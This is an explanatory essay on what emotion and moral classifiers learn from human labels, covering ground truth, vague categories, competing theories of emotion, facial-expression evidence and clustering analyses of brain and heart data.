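# Emotion and moral categories without sharp boundaries: what machine classifiers can learn, and what counts as ground truth

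## What labels teach a classifier, and three meanings of ground truth

A classifier is a computer program that sorts things into categories. An emotion classifier takes in a face, a voice or a piece of writing and returns a word such as "anger" or "joy". A moral classifier takes in a description of an action and returns a verdict such as "wrong" or "acceptable". Researchers and companies have built these programs to moderate online posts, screen for depression, analyze customer feedback and detect hate speech.

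People who build emotion and moral classifiers rarely write down a definition of anger or wrongness. They collect examples that other people have already labeled and train a program on them. This works well for telling cats from dogs, where nearly everyone gives the same answer and a vet could settle the rest. But competent people disagree about what counts as anger or wrongness, and it is not obvious that either category has a fixed boundary. So it is an open question what the program has learned and what would make its answers right or wrong.

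### Fitting a function to examples

Machine-learning researchers call the method supervised learning. Its raw material is a collection of examples with labels. A label is the category, number or set of numbers that goes with an example. An annotator is the person who assigns it, or a model standing in for one. Take an invented text message: "Fine. Do whatever you want." Ten annotators read it and pick one emotion each. Six pick anger, three sadness and one neutral. Builders of data sets commonly store "anger" and drop the other four answers, which leaves a hard label, a single category per example. (A soft label would keep the shares.)

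The classifier is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, often millions or billions of them. Égré's encyclopedia article *Vagueness* (2026) describes how a classifier gets from input to answer. Intermediate layers extract features of the input, and a final layer gives each category a score. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities by giving category k, with score z_k, a probability of e^(z_k) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all categories. Scores of 2.0 for anger, 1.3 for sadness and 0.2 for neutral become probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The program usually reports only the category with the highest probability.

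Training adjusts the function's numbers so that its probabilities fit the labels. The usual penalty for each example is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the function gave to the label. If the label is anger, a probability of 0.60 gives a penalty of 0.51, and a probability of 0.90 gives a penalty of 0.11. An algorithm repeatedly moves every adjustable number slightly in the direction that lowers the total penalty, without being given a definition of anger.

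The builders keep some labelled examples out of training as a test set and count how often the function's answers match those labels. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained a system called Delphi on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations supplied by crowdworkers. It matched 92.8% of the judgements in the test set, which shows that it generalised well to situations it had not seen. But the test labels came from the same sources as the training labels. If the annotators share a prejudice, the function learns it, and reproducing it raises the test score.

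A classifier can also choose only from the categories on its list. The psychologist Barrett (2017), in *Pattern Classification Explained*, imagines a phone app that can only answer "food" or "dessert". If shown a doorknob, it still picks one of the two, because it only computes which category's statistical summary is closer. Similarly, a classifier limited to anger, sadness and neutral cannot label "Fine. Do whatever you want." as resignation, even when the resignation is plain.

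### Three things that go by the name of ground truth

Ground truth is the standard term for the answers that builders use to train and score a classifier. In remote sensing, which has used the term since the 1960s, it meant a measurement somebody made on the ground rather than an interpretation of an image taken from far above. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that even such measurements depend on human choices. One of their cases is a program for classifying the surface of Mars, where the right set of labels depends on what the map is for. A classifier trained on 14 terrain types reached 74% accuracy. After the investigators merged those types into 5 coarser ones, a newly trained classifier reached 92% on the same pixels.

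The argument is sound but incomplete, because it can obscure how ground truths differ in the way someone could find out that a label is wrong. That difference matters a great deal for emotion and morality.

In some fields, a label can be checked against a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the example. Doctors look through an endoscope for early cancer in the gullet, and software can help them. In *Evaluation of an improved computer-aided detection system for Barrett’s neoplasia*, the developers labelled an image as neoplastic if it showed a visible lesion and the tissue removed contained cancer or advanced precancerous change. *Machine learning in GI endoscopy* notes that a biopsy can miss the diseased spot and that pathologists disagree about what they see under the microscope. Still, a doctor who doubts a label can take another sample, or wait and see whether a tumour grows.

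Ground truth can also be a person's report of their own state. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 social media users to submit 729 posts they had written and to label the emotions in them from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Writers have access to things no reader has, but they also forget, tidy up and misname what they felt. The instructions also asked what the post expressed, which is not quite the same as what its writer felt.

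Most often, though, ground truth is the judgement of observers. The standard example in text is *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020), a dataset of 58,009 comments from the discussion site Reddit. The 82 raters were native English speakers from India. Three of them read each comment, and two more joined when no two of the three agreed on any label. The raters had to identify the emotions the writer expressed, but they could not ask the writer, and they did not see who had written the comment or which forum it came from.

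Observers and authors do not agree well on emotion labels. Li and colleagues had six outside annotators and five language models label the same 729 posts, and measured their agreement with the authors' labels using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) suggests one reason. In customer-service chats, observers often marked gratitude and desire where the participants had reported neither, possibly because the observers relied on words like "thank you" and "want". Such words affect how a message reads, but they are rather poor evidence of what the customer felt.

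The labels in emotion data sets are almost all self-reports or observers' judgements. *Datasets for Valence and Arousal Inference* (Schneider, Pavlitska and colleagues, 2025) surveys 25 collections that use two scales, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to activated). In its table, 13 rely on outside observers, 6 on self-report and 6 on both. Eleven of the collections include heart rate, skin conductance or other bodily signals, but these are used to predict the rating, not to check it. Theories of emotion disagree about whether any bodily measurement could check it. Text data sets rely even more on outside labels. Of the 15 that *Fluent but Unfeeling* (Shu, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) compares, 13 carry labels from crowdworkers, trained annotators or experts, and 2 use the writers' own accounts. Schneider and colleagues call outside labels "more objective and consistent".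 They may be more consistent, but observers who agree with one another can still all misread the person they are rating.

Moral data sets also hold observers' judgements. Delphi was trained on such judgements, and Jiang and colleagues state that they describe what people judge and do not prescribe what anyone ought to do. In *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026), 23 trained annotators labelled tweets for moral values, with low to moderate agreement. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) uses the majority verdict of three annotators as a "pragmatic comparison point, not as moral ground truth". An annotator who marks an action as wrong sincerely reports a moral opinion, so in that limited sense the label is also a self-report. No physical test can show that an action is wrong, and whether any other fact could make the opinion correct depends on one's theory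 of moral judgement.

### Four ways to lack a sharp boundary

The oldest puzzle about vague categories is the Greek paradox of the heap. Ten thousand grains make a heap, removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap, and one grain is not a heap. Each statement looks true, but they can't all be true, because removing grains one at a time eventually leaves a single grain. Such categories have borderline degrees, such as a height of 180 cm, at which a man is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. Annoyance shades into anger in the same way, and the two are strongly correlated in the GoEmotions ratings. Some philosophers hold that a sharp line exists and we just don't know where it is. This position is controversial, and it would be little help in building a classifier, because the annotators don't know where the line is either.

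One thing can also belong to two categories at once. *Not All Color Categories Are Equally Stable* (2026) reports an experiment in which people named colours freely in several languages. About 46% of the answers for shades of red were red, 20% were pink and 8% were coral. A pinkish red can be both red and pink. Emotions blend in much the same way, and 17% of the GoEmotions comments have more than one label. One comment, whose writer was caught off guard and laughing, was labelled as both surprise and amusement. The difficulty here comes less from the degree of either emotion than from requiring a single label.

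The boundary of a category depends on context. A toddler one metre tall is tall, but a man of 1.6 metres is not. Jiang and colleagues give a moral example from Delphi's answers: killing a bear is wrong, killing a bear to save a child is okay, and killing a bear to please a child is wrong. "Fine. Do whatever you want." reads as anger at the end of an hour's quarrel, but someone who writes it in reply to "Should I paint the shed green or brown?" may only be giving permission. Raters who see only the message have to imagine the context, and they may imagine different ones.

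Finally, people apply different standards to the same word, even when they know all the circumstances. A sixteen-year-old and a fifty-year-old disagree about what age counts as "old", though both use the word correctly. A word like "good" leaves more room for disagreement, because people can differ over which qualities count and how to weigh them, as well as how much is enough. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) uses 22,451 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. Agreement among the readers who replied ranges from complete consensus to an even split.

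More information can settle disagreements between annotators that come from context, but it may not settle those that come from different standards. A vote tally does not show which kind of disagreement produced it. If six annotators choose anger and three choose sadness, they could have imagined different conversations. They could just as well have imagined the same one, heard both emotions in it, and picked one because the instructions required it.

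In *Philosophical Investigations*, published in 1953 after his death, Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what all games have in common and found no single feature. Board games resemble card games in some respects and card games resemble ball games in others, just as some members of a family share a nose and others a walk. He called this family resemblance. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch explored this idea in experiments. She found that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others, such as a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin, and she proposed that we organise many categories around such prototypes. This would explain how people can use a word competently without a definition, though a category with prototypes can still have a clear boundary (a penguin is an odd bird but certainly a bird).

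### Learning without a boundary

A classifier can learn a category that has no sharp boundary. Égré models "tall" by supposing that the height at which the word begins to apply varies around 180 cm, with a standard deviation of 5 cm. If we treat this variation as a difference between speakers, 16% of them would call a 175 cm man tall, 50% a 180 cm man, and 84% a 185 cm man. The share of speakers who apply the word rises with height in a smooth S-shaped curve.

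Suppose a classifier is trained on many such yes-or-no answers. If a share p of people call a man of a given height tall, and the classifier outputs the probability q, its average penalty at that height is −p·ln(q) − (1−p)·ln(1−q). The slope with respect to q is −p/q + (1−p)/(1−q), which is zero exactly when q equals p. The penalty is therefore lowest when the output equals the share of people who say yes, and with enough answers and a flexible enough classifier, training recovers the curve. If the builders first replaced the answers at each height with the majority's answer, minimizing the same penalty would push the classifier towards a sudden jump at 180 cm, even though the speakers never agreed on that boundary.

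People differ in what they mean by a colour name, so White, Togneri and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Distributions of Meant Color*, built a model that takes in a name such as "very dark orange" and returns a probability distribution over colours. Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, tested six small models that answer questions about images. The models named 83% to 100% of 111 typical, saturated samples as people do. All six did worse on the full set of 330 samples, where they matched two computational models of human colour naming 64% to 83% of the time. Accuracy fell on the less typical colours, where people also agree least, so some of the drop may come from the vagueness of colour words rather than from errors by the models.

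People usually reimpose a sharp line when they use a classifier's output. A moderation tool that flags messages with an anger probability above 0.5 will flag a message that scores 0.6, but a tool with a cut-off of 0.9 will let it through. The choice of cut-off depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss, and the meaning of "anger" does not determine where to set it.

### Using the word and detecting the thing

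Success of this kind shows that a machine can reproduce how people apply a word, but not that it can detect the state or value people take the word to name. With "tall" the two abilities hardly differ, because once somebody has measured the man and surveyed the speakers, there is nothing left to find out. But a classifier that gives "Fine. Do whatever you want." probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 has perfectly reproduced the split among its ten annotators, while the sender may have been furious, or may have been busy and meant it.

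El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, trained models on observers' ratings of podcast speech and tested them on recordings of people who spoke unrehearsed and then immediately rated their own feelings. Their measure is 1 when predictions and ratings match exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated. Against observers' ratings of these recordings, the best models scored 0.48 for arousal and 0.64 for valence. Against the speakers' own ratings, the scores fell to nearly 0 for arousal and about 0.3 for valence. The valence score was higher, between 0.6 and 0.8, when a language model estimated that the topic was of great personal importance to the speaker.

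The gap was far smaller in a second collection, where actors had rated themselves after watching their own recordings. El-Tawil and colleagues think the timing of the ratings likely explains this. A person watching a recording of themselves is partly an observer, so self-report is not a fixed standard either.

Even this comparison is unavailable for moral labels, because an action has no equivalent of a speaker's own report that observers misread her. Machidon and colleagues found that three leading language models matched the majority verdict on 88% to 89% of 500 items, but often cited different moral principles from the annotators. On everyday actions, the overlap in principles between models and annotators was 0.35, where 1 means identical selections. The overlap among annotators was only 0.42, so the models differed from the annotators not much more than the annotators differed from one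 another. These figures all concern how people and machines apply and defend the word "wrong". A test of whether a machine detects wrongness would first need an account of what else a moral label has to match.

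## Deciding what an emotion label refers to

Unlike a moral label, an emotion label has an obvious candidate for what it refers to, which is the emotion of the person who appears in the picture or sent the message. But psychologists have argued for more than a century about what an emotion is, and anyone who builds a data set takes a side in that argument, often without noticing. An annotator's label can be wrong only if there is some fact it fails to match, and the leading theories disagree about what that fact is.

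*Context Reconsidered* (Barrett, 2022) describes a photograph of a woman with furrowed eyebrows, eyes pinched tight and a gaping mouth. Viewers who see only her face think she is terrified. The full picture shows the tennis player Serena Williams, who has just beaten her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. An annotator who labels the cropped face "fear" is wrong under all of these theories, but for a different reason under each.

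### A type, a region or a population

Basic emotion theory goes back to work that the psychologists Paul Ekman and Carroll Izard began in the 1960s. Its supporters hold that a small set of emotions (usually anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) evolved to deal with problems our ancestors kept meeting, and that each has its own pattern of facial movements and bodily changes. In *Emotion Measurement*, Barrett and Westlin (2021), who reject the theory, compare this pattern to a fingerprint, which varies with the surface and the pressure of the finger but still identifies one person. Supporters likewise expect variation, since some angry people will suppress a scowl in front of the boss. Hardly anyone thinks that all anger looks alike. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) quote Keltner and Cordaro, two psychologists from this tradition,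 as denying that any facial or vocal pattern goes with every experience of an emotion.

On this view "anger" works rather like the name of a disease. The label is false if the person was in some other state, even if every annotator chose it, and a lone dissenter can be right. The theory also offers a way to catch some errors. Ekman and his colleague Wallace Friesen devised the Facial Action Coding System, which gives a number to each visible muscle movement, or action unit. Published descriptions of the fearful face differ in detail, but all those that Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues tabulate include raised upper eyelids. Williams had her eyes pinched tight, so a trained coder would have had grounds to doubt the label "fear". The photograph is therefore better evidence against relying on untrained annotators than against basic emotion theory.

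Semantic space theory, which the psychologists Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner developed, treats emotions as distinct but without borders between them. *Semantic Space Theory* describes more than 20 kinds of emotion that often blend. An emotional episode is like a point on a map with an axis for each kind, perhaps with a lot of anger, some disgust and a trace of sadness. A label then names a region of the map, and mistakes come in degrees. If Williams felt something between triumph and relief, either word alone would be incomplete, while "fear" would be far off. If two annotators choose "anger" and "disgust" for a blend of the two, each has correctly reported part of it. The builders still have to decide whether their map shows what people feel or what observers see in them, because the two may not match.

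Constructionists, the best known of whom are James Russell and Barrett herself, deny that the instances of an emotion share a signature. They think of anger as a population of varied episodes that people group together for some purpose. Barrett and Lida, in *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields*, give the example of a dandelion, which is food in a salad, a weed in a garden and a flower in a bouquet. The plant's own properties don't determine which of these it is. Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, argue that people set the boundary of an emotion category by agreeing on which differences to notice and which to ignore.

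A label can still be wrong under constructionism, and Barrett insists that emotions are physically real. An annotator can misjudge how a person made sense of her own situation, or can use a word in a way that other speakers don't. The label "fear" is wrong in both ways for Williams, although much of the blame belongs to whoever cropped the photograph, since the tennis match is part of what gave her face its meaning. The hard case is a man who shouts and insists that he isn't angry, but seems furious to everyone else in the room. A basic emotion theorist would say that either he or the others are wrong. A constructionist has no further fact to settle the disagreement, so whoever builds the data set needs to record whose view each label represents.

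The same output can therefore mean different things. In 2005, emotion recognition software rated the Mona Lisa as 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry (Northeastern Global News, *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?*, 2026). A basic emotion theorist would most naturally read these numbers as probabilities for a single underlying emotion, in which case the Mona Lisa is probably not disgusted at all. A semantic space theorist could read them as proportions in a blend, with a little disgust mixed into the happiness. A constructionist could read them as predictions of the words viewers would choose. These readings need different tests, and the percentages alone don't show which one applies.

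### How often angry people scowl

Most of the evidence for basic emotion theory comes from experiments in which people look at posed faces and pick an emotion word from a short list. Barrett cites a 2002 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, in which Western participants chose the expected word about 85% of the time and participants elsewhere chose it somewhat less often. Supporters argue that a signal and the ability to read it must have evolved together, so if people recognise a scowl as anger, angry people must scowl. Barrett replies that the short list influences the answers. When participants can use their own words, they also see concentration, hunger or a wish to be left alone in a scowl.

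Even without that objection, agreement about posed scowls only shows what people associate with anger. Finding out what angry people do with their faces requires observing angry people. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues distinguish reliability, the probability of a scowl given anger, from specificity, which concerns how rarely people scowl when they are not angry. An annotator or a classifier needs the probability of anger given a scowl, which can't be worked out from reliability alone. Barrett and colleagues count rates of 70% to 90% as strong support for the common belief that faces reveal emotions, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak. These cut-offs are conventions, though researchers on both sides of the debate have used them.

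*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) pooled studies of whether the six classic emotions occur together with their predicted expressions. The average co-occurrence was 0.13 for full expressions and 0.23 when partial expressions were also counted. The intensity of the reported emotion and that of the predicted expression had an average correlation of 0.30. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise.

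The often-repeated figure that people scowl in about 35% of episodes of anger comes from Barrett's account of this meta-analysis. It includes partial scowls, in which only some of the predicted movements appear. Across the six emotions, 87% of almost 4,000 participants did not show the full predicted expressions. In 2019 Barrett put the average for scowling in anger at about 25%, as reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, and a study of actors found about 30%. The figures differ because they come from different sets of studies and different rules for what counts as a scowl. All of them fall in the weak band, and in most episodes of anger people do not scowl.

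Supporters of basic emotion theory drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, see a substantial association between emotions and the predicted facial signals. By their comparison, it is as large as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the effects reported in earlier meta-analyses in personality and social psychology. Barrett answers that an effect can be large by the field's standards and still leave many false alarms and misses when someone tries to read one person's face.

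I think both sides are right about their own question.

A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that anger and scowling are linked, but the intensity of one accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the other (0.30 squared). That is far too little to use a scowl to check an annotator's label.

A weakness of these studies is that the researchers had to judge who was angry from people's reports or from a film or task meant to provoke the emotion. If a film meant to anger everyone angered only half of them, the calm half would lower the scowling rate. Basic emotion theorists can reasonably suspect that the true link between anger and scowling is stronger than the pooled figures suggest, but nobody can say how much stronger without a better way to tell who was angry.

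### Actors and infants

Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021), in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, used 604 photographs of 155 professional actors, each responding to a detailed scenario, such as a biker who comes out of a bar just as a Porsche backs into his Harley. Without seeing the photographs, 839 people read the scenarios and rated how strongly each scenario evoked each of 13 emotions. The highest-rated emotion became the scenario's category. Three certified coders then recorded the action units in each face.

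To compare a pose with the predicted expression, the researchers divided twice the number of action units they shared by the total number in both. Suppose the predicted expression for anger combines lowered brows, raised upper lids, tightened lids and tightened lips. An actor who lowers his brows, tightens his lids, raises his upper lip and parts his lips shares two of those four action units, so he scores 2 × 2 / 8 = 0.5. The researchers counted a score of 0.4 or higher as a match, so this partial overlap would count. Even so, the median score reached 0.4 for only four of the 13 emotions: awe (0.63, from just two scenarios), happiness (0.50), fear (0.44) and surprise (0.44). Actors scowled in about 30% of the anger scenarios, and about half of all scowls occurred in scenarios that raters had assigned to another emotion.

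Supporters of basic emotion theory often expect stronger feelings to produce clearer expressions. Le Mau and colleagues tested this by repeating the analysis on the 444 most intense scenarios. The average match fell only slightly, from 0.32 to 0.30, but the average share of false positives rose from 58% to 77%. This may be because intense scenes tend to involve several emotions at once.

Actors are a debatable choice. They know how to make a feeling visible, which should favour the theory, but a good actor also avoids clichés, and their directions described a character in a scene and seldom named an emotion. The still photographs leave out the timing of a movement. The label "anger" means that readers thought the scenario would evoke anger, and nobody measured what the actors felt. We can learn a lot from the results about how skilled people portray emotional situations, but less about the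 faces of people who are really angry.

In a 2026 paper in *Communications Psychology*, Katie Hoemann, Jeffrey Girard and their co-authors used monthly, hour-long home recordings of infants aged 6 to 17 months to study how often babies see the textbook expressions at home (KU News, *Babies rarely see exaggerated facial expressions used in emotion research*). The babies rarely saw full faces, and when they did, the faces rarely matched the predicted expressions exactly. Happiness was the most common, at 12% of the time that a full face was in view.

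The recordings show how common an expression is, which is a different quantity from the 35%. A scowl could be rare around babies because adults are seldom angry in front of them. Basic emotion theorists who think the expressions are innate can also accept the finding, because their view doesn't require babies to see many examples. The finding does count against treating exaggerated posed faces as samples of everyday life. If a classifier is trained on such faces, few of the faces it processes in an ordinary living room will look like them.

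### Heart rate, breathing and sweat

Siegel and colleagues found no signature that clearly distinguished one emotion from another in the autonomic nervous system, which controls heart rate, breathing and sweating and may be harder to disguise than the face. They pooled 202 studies in which researchers induced emotions in healthy adults, for instance with films or mental imagery, and measured autonomic responses. Across the emotion categories, average effects showed an increase on 59.4% of the measures, but the pattern of increases did not clearly differ between emotions. Siegel and colleagues also ran a classifier on the measures together, in case the signature lay in a combination, and it did not clearly separate the emotions either.

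Studies of the same emotion also disagreed with one another. For 54% of the average effects, about 30% or more of the variation reflected real differences between studies rather than sampling error. The method of inducing the emotion explained little of these differences. The psychologist Robert Levenson has argued that laboratory methods are often too weak to produce the full response, and few experiments do make people as angry as an unfaithful partner would. But Siegel and colleagues point out that if researchers blame the method for every missing signature, no result could count against the theory.

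Constructionists face a similar problem, because they predict variation and that prediction is easy to satisfy. To support their view, they have to say in advance which episodes of anger will raise the heart rate and which won't. Siegel and colleagues offer a principle for this. The body prepares for the action that a situation calls for, so shouting in anger and freezing in anger should produce different bodily responses. The failure to find a single signature doesn't settle whether this principle is right, and studies that compared actions within one emotion would test it more directly.

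Basic emotion theorists can also argue that episodes of anger could share a cause in the brain even if they differ in facial expression and heart rate, as patients with the same illness can have different symptoms. Researchers have looked for such a cause by applying classifiers to brain scans. If they found one, "anger" would name a type after all, and whether a person was angry wouldn't depend on any perceiver. An annotator with a photograph and a heart-rate trace still couldn't reliably tell whether the person was angry.

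### What a weak cue is worth

Even a weak link between scowling and anger is informative, but how often a scowl indicates anger depends on how common anger is. In the actors' photographs, raters assigned 128 of the 604 scenarios, or 21%, to anger. If the actors scowled in 30% of those and produced as many scowls elsewhere, they scowled in about 8% of the other scenarios. Suppose the same rates held in an office where people are angry 5% of the time. In 1,000 observations there would be 50 angry moments with 15 scowls, and 950 other moments with about 77 scowls. Only 16% of the scowls would come from someone who was angry, so a program that labeled every scowl as anger would be wrong about five times out of six. A scowl would still triple the probability of anger, from 5% to 16%.

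Other cues can raise the probability further. Suppose, for illustration, that a raised voice is five times as common in angry moments as in others. A scowl and a raised voice together would bring the probability of anger to about 49%. If the person has also just read an insulting email, and such emails are ten times as common before angry moments as before others, it reaches about 91%. This calculation assumes that the cues are independent given whether the person is angry. In practice, someone straining to be heard over a drill may both scowl and shout, so the real gain would be smaller. Even so, a facial expression that is nearly useless alone can be useful when combined with other cues, so the reply to the constructionists' figures stands.

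People seem to combine cues in much this way. Le Mau and colleagues had one group rate the actors' faces alone and another rate the faces together with their scenarios. The combined ratings correlated more strongly with ratings of the scenario alone (median correlation 0.84) than with ratings of the face alone (0.66). The face still contributed, and for ratings of anger its separate contribution was not smaller than the scenario's. Steward, Mewton and colleagues, who pooled 1,020 effects from 37 articles on this question, note that posture and scene change the emotion people see in a face, and that the face also changes how people interpret the posture and scene.

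Semantic space theorists add that a test of six standard expressions can't show everything a face can convey, since people also tilt their heads, cover their mouths and laugh through tears. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* used software to measure 31 action units and five other actions, such as putting a hand over the face, in 45,231 videos of people's reactions. It describes 12 dimensions of facial expression that differentiate emotional experiences. These results are good evidence against the view that faces carry only a crude signal. They don't show how often one person's expression reveals that person's feeling, because a difference that is clear across thousands of videos can be unreliable in any one of them.

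Barrett's more basic complaint about several of the large studies by Cowen, Keltner and their colleagues is that researchers chose the material with emotion categories in mind. In one study, English speakers in India searched YouTube for clips likely to contain emotional expressions and labelled 186,744 of them. A network trained on those labels then classified more than 6 million videos, and nobody could check the results against what the people in the videos felt. In another study, Cowen and Keltner let some participants type their own answers, with suggestions from a list of 600 emotion terms. These answers did not differ statistically from those of participants who chose from a short list. This partly addresses the worry about short lists, but not the one about how the researchers picked the faces.

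### Blurred edges and the status of "anger"

Semantic space theorists such as Cowen and Keltner and constructionists such as Barrett both deny that sharp lines separate the emotions, but for different reasons. For Cowen and Keltner, anger is like a mountain. No line marks where it ends and the next one begins, but its summit exists whether or not anyone draws a map. For Barrett, anger is more like the category "weed", which has no sharp edge because gardeners want different things from their gardens, and botanists don't expect to find a natural center for it.

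*Semantic Space Theory* argues that concepts such as "anger" are primary in how people experience and recognise emotion, ahead of valence and arousal. Typical anger and typical fear are both unpleasant and activated, so they score almost the same on valence and arousal, yet people rarely confuse being angry with being afraid. Cowen, Keltner and their colleagues present their conclusion as a refutation of constructionism.

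Barrett and Westlin reply that no constructionist has ever claimed that two scales are enough. Valence and arousal are necessary for describing an episode of emotion, just as height and weight are necessary for describing a patient, but they leave most of it out. The reply is fair, but two earlier constructionist theories did put valence and arousal first. Barrett and Lida explain that in Russell's 2003 theory, an emotion arises when a person categorises a feeling that already has some valence and arousal. Barrett's earlier theory had a similar sequence. In her current theory, valence and arousal no longer come first, and are instead summaries that the brain computes while it makes sense of a situation. Evidence that "anger" precedes valence and arousal would therefore be a serious problem for Russell's 2003 theory and a much smaller one for Barrett's current theory.

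Researchers still disagree about where emotion categories come from. If people consistently sort episodes into anger and fear, the episodes themselves may fall into those groups, or people may have learned the same concepts and applied them. Agreement on the words fits both explanations. A better test would look for groups without using the words. Le Mau and colleagues partly did this by having an algorithm group the actors' scenarios and choosing the grouping in which the faces were most alike. It produced 80 clusters, of which 34 had at least moderately similar faces. Of those 34, only one resembled the predicted expression for a single emotion (fear), and another resembled a mixture of fear and surprise. This slightly favours the constructionists, but the algorithm still relied on emotion words because it grouped scenarios by their ratings on 13 of them, and ten of the 12 most consistent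 clusters contained only two to four photographs.

Storing only valence and arousal is neither a neutral choice nor a constructionist one, though builders of data sets sometimes treat it as one or the other. A semantic space theorist would object that the two scales discard the difference between anger and fear. A constructionist would also object, and would add that the ratings can't be filled in afterwards from the category, because some episodes of anger are pleasant. An annotator who marks a gloating, furious man as both angry and enjoying himself may be right, and a data set can preserve that answer only if it stores both the word and the ratings.

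## What a classifier's accuracy shows about emotion categories

Researchers looking for something in the brain that all episodes of an emotion share usually scan people while inducing fear, happiness or sadness, then train a classifier to identify the emotion from the scan. If the classifier does better than guessing, many researchers treat the pattern it relies on as a biomarker, a physical sign of the emotion, and conclude that the emotion is a category that exists in nature.

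A classifier can beat chance even when the boundaries between its categories are arbitrary, so its accuracy doesn't show that the categories are natural groups. Suppose someone trains a classifier to guess a child's school year from her height. It will easily beat chance, because older children tend to be taller. But school years exist only because an education authority picked a cut-off date, and children born the day before it are no taller, on average, than children born the day after.

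A classifier can also use any difference that correlates with the labels. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* (Azari, Westlin and colleagues, 2020) discusses an analysis that pooled brain activity from many earlier experiments and distinguished emotions across them. The experimenters had induced different emotions in different ways, and the method of induction could also be classified above chance. If most fear experiments use pictures and most sadness experiments use recalled memories, a classifier can score well by detecting whether someone is looking at a picture.

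Azari and colleagues note that the brain patterns researchers report for the same emotion also differ between studies, as the heart and sweat measures do. Small samples and differences in how laboratories process scans may explain some of this variation. Still, if each of these classifiers had found the fingerprint of fear, their patterns for fear should match.

### Finding groups without labels

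In clustering, a program gets the measurements without any labels and groups similar examples together. If scans of frightened people formed their own group, the researchers' labels could not have created it.

K-means, the simplest common method for grouping examples, requires the user to choose the number of groups. It then places that many centres so that the examples lie as close as possible to the nearest one. If the number is set to 27, it returns 27 groups, whether or not the data contain any. A Gaussian mixture model is more flexible. It describes the data as several clouds, each dense in the middle and thin at the edges. An algorithm starts with a guess about where the clouds are, calculates how likely each example is to belong to each cloud, moves and reshapes the clouds to fit, and repeats the last two steps until little changes.

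Adding clouds almost always improves the fit, so researchers need a rule for when to stop. Azari and colleagues chose the model with the lowest Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which is k·ln(n) − 2·ln(L). Here k is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, n is the number of examples, and L measures how probable the data are under the fitted model. With 180 examples, each extra adjustable number adds ln(180), or about 5.2, to the BIC, so it lowers the total only if it raises 2·ln(L) by more than that. If the model with one cloud has the lowest BIC, the method has found no separate groups.

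A long, curved band of points with no gaps may need three clusters to cover it, so the best-fitting number of clusters isn't a count of natural kinds.

### Brain scans, heartbeats and video ratings

Azari and colleagues ran both kinds of analysis on three existing data sets. In the first, 16 people lay in a scanner and listened to short scenarios written to evoke fear, happiness or sadness. Each person heard 30 scenarios per emotion, twice each, for a total of 180 trials. A classifier trained on five-sixths of a person's trials and tested on the rest chose the intended emotion 46.06% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. If one presentation of a scenario was used for training and the other for testing, the classifier may have beaten chance partly by recognising the scenario rather than the emotion.

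Clustering the same scans did not separate the three emotions. The best number of clusters, judged by the Bayesian information criterion, was one for eight of the people, two for six and three for the remaining two. When there was more than one cluster, each contained fear, happiness and sadness trials. The clusters didn't match how pleasant or activating the scenarios were either, and the researchers could not work out what they did match.

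The second data set came from daily life. For 14 days, 46 people wore heart monitors, and a phone prompted them to name their emotion whenever the time between heartbeats changed markedly while they were not moving. Participants labeled their emotions in their own words, so the labels did not depend on the assumption that a puppy video, for example, makes everyone happy. The classifier used six measures of heart activity, such as the volume of blood per beat, to predict which of a person's three most common words went with each episode, and its accuracy averaged 47.1%.

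If someone answers "happy" 60% of the time, a program that always answers "happy" will be 60% accurate, so chance accuracy can be higher than one in three. Azari and colleagues therefore retrained the classifier 1,000 times on shuffled labels, and the average accuracy with the real labels fell within the top 5% of the results. This is evidence of a modest link between heart activity and emotion words. An earlier clustering of the same heart data had found that the number of clusters varied from person to person and that each cluster contained several emotion words. One participant with four clusters had used 26 different words over the two weeks, and the classifier still predicted that person's top three with 82% accuracy.

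For the third data set, Azari and colleagues reused ratings of 2,185 short videos. Some viewers had ticked which of 34 emotion words described what they felt, and others had rated each video on 14 scales, including valence, arousal and safety. Azari and colleagues labeled each video with the word that most viewers ticked, and kept the nine labels common enough to train on, which did not include anger. A classifier given only the 14 average ratings picked the right label 47.04% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. Clustering the same ratings produced only three groups.

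The largest mixture that Azari and colleagues describe combined videos labelled adoration, aesthetic appreciation, awe, nostalgia, romance and sexual desire. They correctly count this as a mismatch with the labels, but those six are also the broadly pleasant labels among the nine. The other three are anxiety, disgust and fear. So the clustering seems to have found a real division that is coarser than the labels, and the classifier could make finer distinctions within it.

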